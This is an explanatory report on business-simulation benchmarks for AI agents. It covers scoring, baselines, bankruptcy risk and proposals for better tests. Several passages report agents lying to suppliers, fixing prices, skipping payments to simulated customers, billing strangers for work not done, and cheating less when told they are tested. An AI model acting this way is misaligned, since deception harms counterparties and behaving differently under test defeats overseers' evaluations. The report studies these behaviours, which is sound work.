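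| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 | $3.8 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 | $0.8–1.6 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 | At most $365,346 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $59,625 | 2 | $19,875 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $43,598 | 0 | At most $43,598 |

The top three stay in the same order, so choosing the best runs did not create their lead. The choice matters more lower in the ranking, where Claude Haiku 4.5 places above Kimi K2.6 although two of Haiku's three companies went bankrupt and none of Kimi's did. An owner with only one company might reject even some of the leaders, since GPT-5.6 Sol usually went bankrupt. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it lost at least 63% of its starting money.

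Three runs are also too few to measure the risk of bankruptcy. A model that goes bankrupt half the time would still survive all three runs one time in eight.

A model's best runs are the right measure of whether it can do something at all, which matters to anyone assessing a dangerous ability. A business owner also needs to know how the model does on average and in its bad runs. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard can show a geometric mean, which gives bad runs more weight than an ordinary mean does. For two runs that end with $20,000 and $200, the ordinary mean is $10,100 and the geometric mean is $2,000.

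### What each comparison establishes

The comparisons used in these tests answer different questions, and an agent can look strong against one and weak against another.

| Comparison | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Whether the agent's actions were worth their cost | The rules may make inaction very good or very bad |
| Simple rule | Whether case-by-case decisions add anything to a fixed routine | Researchers can choose a poor rule, or tune a good one to the test |
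| Beginners | Whether the agent copes with an unfamiliar task as well as a newcomer | Most people who do the job for a living would do better |
| Experts | Whether the agent could compete with people who do the job | Experts are expensive, and long tests take up many hours |
| All-knowing script | How much room there is for improvement | No honest player has the same information |

An agent that did nothing would have won MMM-Bench, where an idle business keeps all its money. In Vending-Bench 2 the same agent would fail, because the $2 daily fee would use up its starting $500 in 250 days. Beating an idle agent is therefore much more of an achievement in MMM-Bench than in Vending-Bench 2, where it shows very little.

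In FM-Bench, the football simulation, Wang and colleagues used four scripts: one acted at random, one did nothing, one followed sensible rules and one read the hidden facts. They adjusted the scoring formula until the scripts ranked in that order, then stopped changing it before they tested any models. The order of the scripts is a design choice and not a finding, but the models' scores against them are still informative. The three scripts without hidden information lost their jobs for good in seven of nine runs, so much of the models' lead over those three may come from staying employed.

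The all-knowing script has a different problem, because it differs from the agents in both method and information. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same agent the hidden facts in some runs. Any improvement would come from the added information, and any remaining gap between the agent and the script would come from the agent's poorer decisions.

The most important missing comparison is with human experts in the business simulations. Forecasting bots have answered the same new questions as professional forecasters, which gives some indication of how they measure up to professionals. No comparable group of experienced shopkeepers or software executives has played the business simulations.

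### Suppliers who believe anything

Chen and colleagues object that Vending-Bench's simulated suppliers can reward empty promises, and the suppliers can also reward lies. In a run that Andon Labs describes, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier for a price of $1.00, but the supplier refused. Claude then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price.

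A real wholesaler might have believed this too, since buyers do bluff. But it might also have asked for an invoice, or refused to sell below cost whatever the buyer said. Nobody knows how often real suppliers would give in, so we can't tell how much of this profit the agent would still make outside the simulation.

CEO-Bench avoids this problem by using explicit rules, so an agent cannot talk its customers into subscribing. But rules can be wrong too, and the June version's rule on usage quotas may have inflated the scores.

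Real-money tests remove both kinds of error, because real customers decide whether to buy. These tests cannot show why a business failed, since nobody can rerun the same week with a different price. They also produce little data when hardly anyone buys. All of MMM-Bench's evidence about what customers wanted comes from 12 sales.

An unrealistic simulation could still be useful if models that did well in it also did well in real businesses. Testing this would require running many models in both settings. MMM-Bench included only three, which can be ranked in six orders, so its ranking would exactly match a simulation's by chance one time in six.

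### When profit rewards lying or doing nothing

Under the instructions for Vending-Bench 2, the agent is "judged solely" on its final bank balance, so a successful lie raises the score. To separate lies from errors, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose.

Agents can pursue the goal without lying. GPT-6 Astra received the same instructions, never lied, and had the highest average of any model. GPT-6 Sol lied and earned 7% less. Two models are too few to establish that honesty raises earnings, but they show that an honest agent can rank first. The fault lies partly with the models that lied and partly with a score that doesn't distinguish honest agents from dishonest ones.

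Models also seem selective about which rules they break. Claude Fable 5 lied and fixed prices in its simulations but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model is more likely to avoid misconduct that is easy to detect than misconduct that does serious harm, but warns against reading too much into one test.

Tests with real money have the same weakness. In Bottleneck Labs' trial of seven models, Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. No agent in the trial earned anything from a customer, so if one recipient had paid before Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, a ranking by revenue would have put Qwen first.

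Astra's inaction in MMM-Bench is different because the goal was at fault. A profit target over 77 hours favours spending very little. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), however, Andon Labs thought that Astra held back more out of pessimism than because of data. Researchers can't tell from the final balance whether Astra calculated carefully or made a timid guess that happened to be right. To find out, they would have to put the agent in a market where investment pays and see whether it invests.

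Designers can close some loopholes in the scoring. In FM-Bench, Wang and colleagues reduce the positive part of the score if a manager's run ends early, multiplying it by:

0.8 × (years completed / 20)^1.5

A manager who is permanently out after ten years keeps 28% of the points, and one who lasts 19 years keeps 74%. A separate term in the score for squad value stops a manager from selling every player to raise cash. CEO-Bench has no such protection because it counts only the final cash. GPT-5.6 Sol came second on it despite having no customers left by day 420 of its best run.

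### Agents that suspect a test

Some agents treat simulated people differently because they are simulated. Andon Labs reports that in one Vending-Bench run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Such remarks show that the model considered that the customers were simulated, but not whether it would have paid a real one. Controlled comparisons provide better evidence, but those published so far use other kinds of tasks.

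peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line, which told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, and the author calls the findings very tentative.

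The OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its results. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted them substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

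These findings may be compatible, because the line that peralice added told Fable 5.2 what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark. The models may therefore respond less to being tested than to what they believe the tester wants. In a business simulation, an agent might lie more if it thinks the test is about profit and less if it thinks the test is about honesty. An agent that expects traps might order too little, as Fable 5.2 apparently did in Vending-Bench 2.

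Models now recognize that they are being tested often enough to matter when interpreting results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse, which one would need to know to correct the results.

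One proposed remedy is to keep details of tests out of models' training data. Cam (2026) argues in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that this is technically feasible, but acknowledges that the case for it rests mainly on intuition and conceptual arguments. This remedy might have helped with Fable 5.2, which recalled the Vending-Bench paper, but it wouldn't stop a model from becoming suspicious when its suppliers behave oddly.

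Real businesses reduce the problem without removing it, because an agent may take a real business for a test.

### A more informative test

A better test would begin with many simulated runs. For example, each agent could manage a company once in each of 20 newly generated markets. If an agent survived all 20 runs, researchers could say with 95% confidence that its risk of bankruptcy was below about 14%, whereas surviving three out of three would only put it below about 63%. Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265, so 20 similar runs would cost about $5,300, which is manageable.

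All agents should face the same 20 markets, so that less of the difference between their results is due to luck. Chen and colleagues' simulator already makes this possible because it draws random numbers separately for each part of the market. Two agents that pay for market research therefore discover the same customer groups in the same order, whatever else they do.

The runs must also be long enough for early spending to pay off. Based on its experience with long-running models, OpenAI argues that the most useful tests match real use in the range and length of tasks. It found that progress on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use. A business test should therefore cover months at least, and the agent should not know the exact final day, or it may shut the company down to collect the cash.

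To measure adaptation, researchers could create two versions of each market that are identical until a date hidden from the agent. On that date, a competitor launches a better product or the main supplier closes in one version only. An agent that adapts well should change its plan in that version and mostly keep it in the other. The comparison would distinguish such an agent from one that changes its plan without good reason or fails to change it when it should. A third version could shorten only the delay between decisions and results.

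Researchers should compare the agent's results with those from doing nothing, from a simple rule they tuned in other markets, and from experienced managers who have had a few practice runs. They should also give the agent the hidden facts in some runs. They should report the average result, the worst runs and the number of bankruptcies as well as the best run.

Researchers should measure an agent's conduct separately from its profit. They could count lies using Andon Labs' rule, along with unpaid refunds and broken agreements, and report profit with and without the money the agent gained by deception. They could also vary the purpose they give the agent for the test, for example profit in some runs and honesty in others. An agent whose behaviour changed with the stated purpose would be poorly suited to unsupervised work.

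In the last stage, each model would run about 24 businesses with real money for several months, starting them at different times of year. People would also start businesses under the same rules. Before any of the businesses opened, the researchers would publish their predicted ranking of the models, based on the simulation. With five models, a random guess would get the whole ranking right one time in 120.
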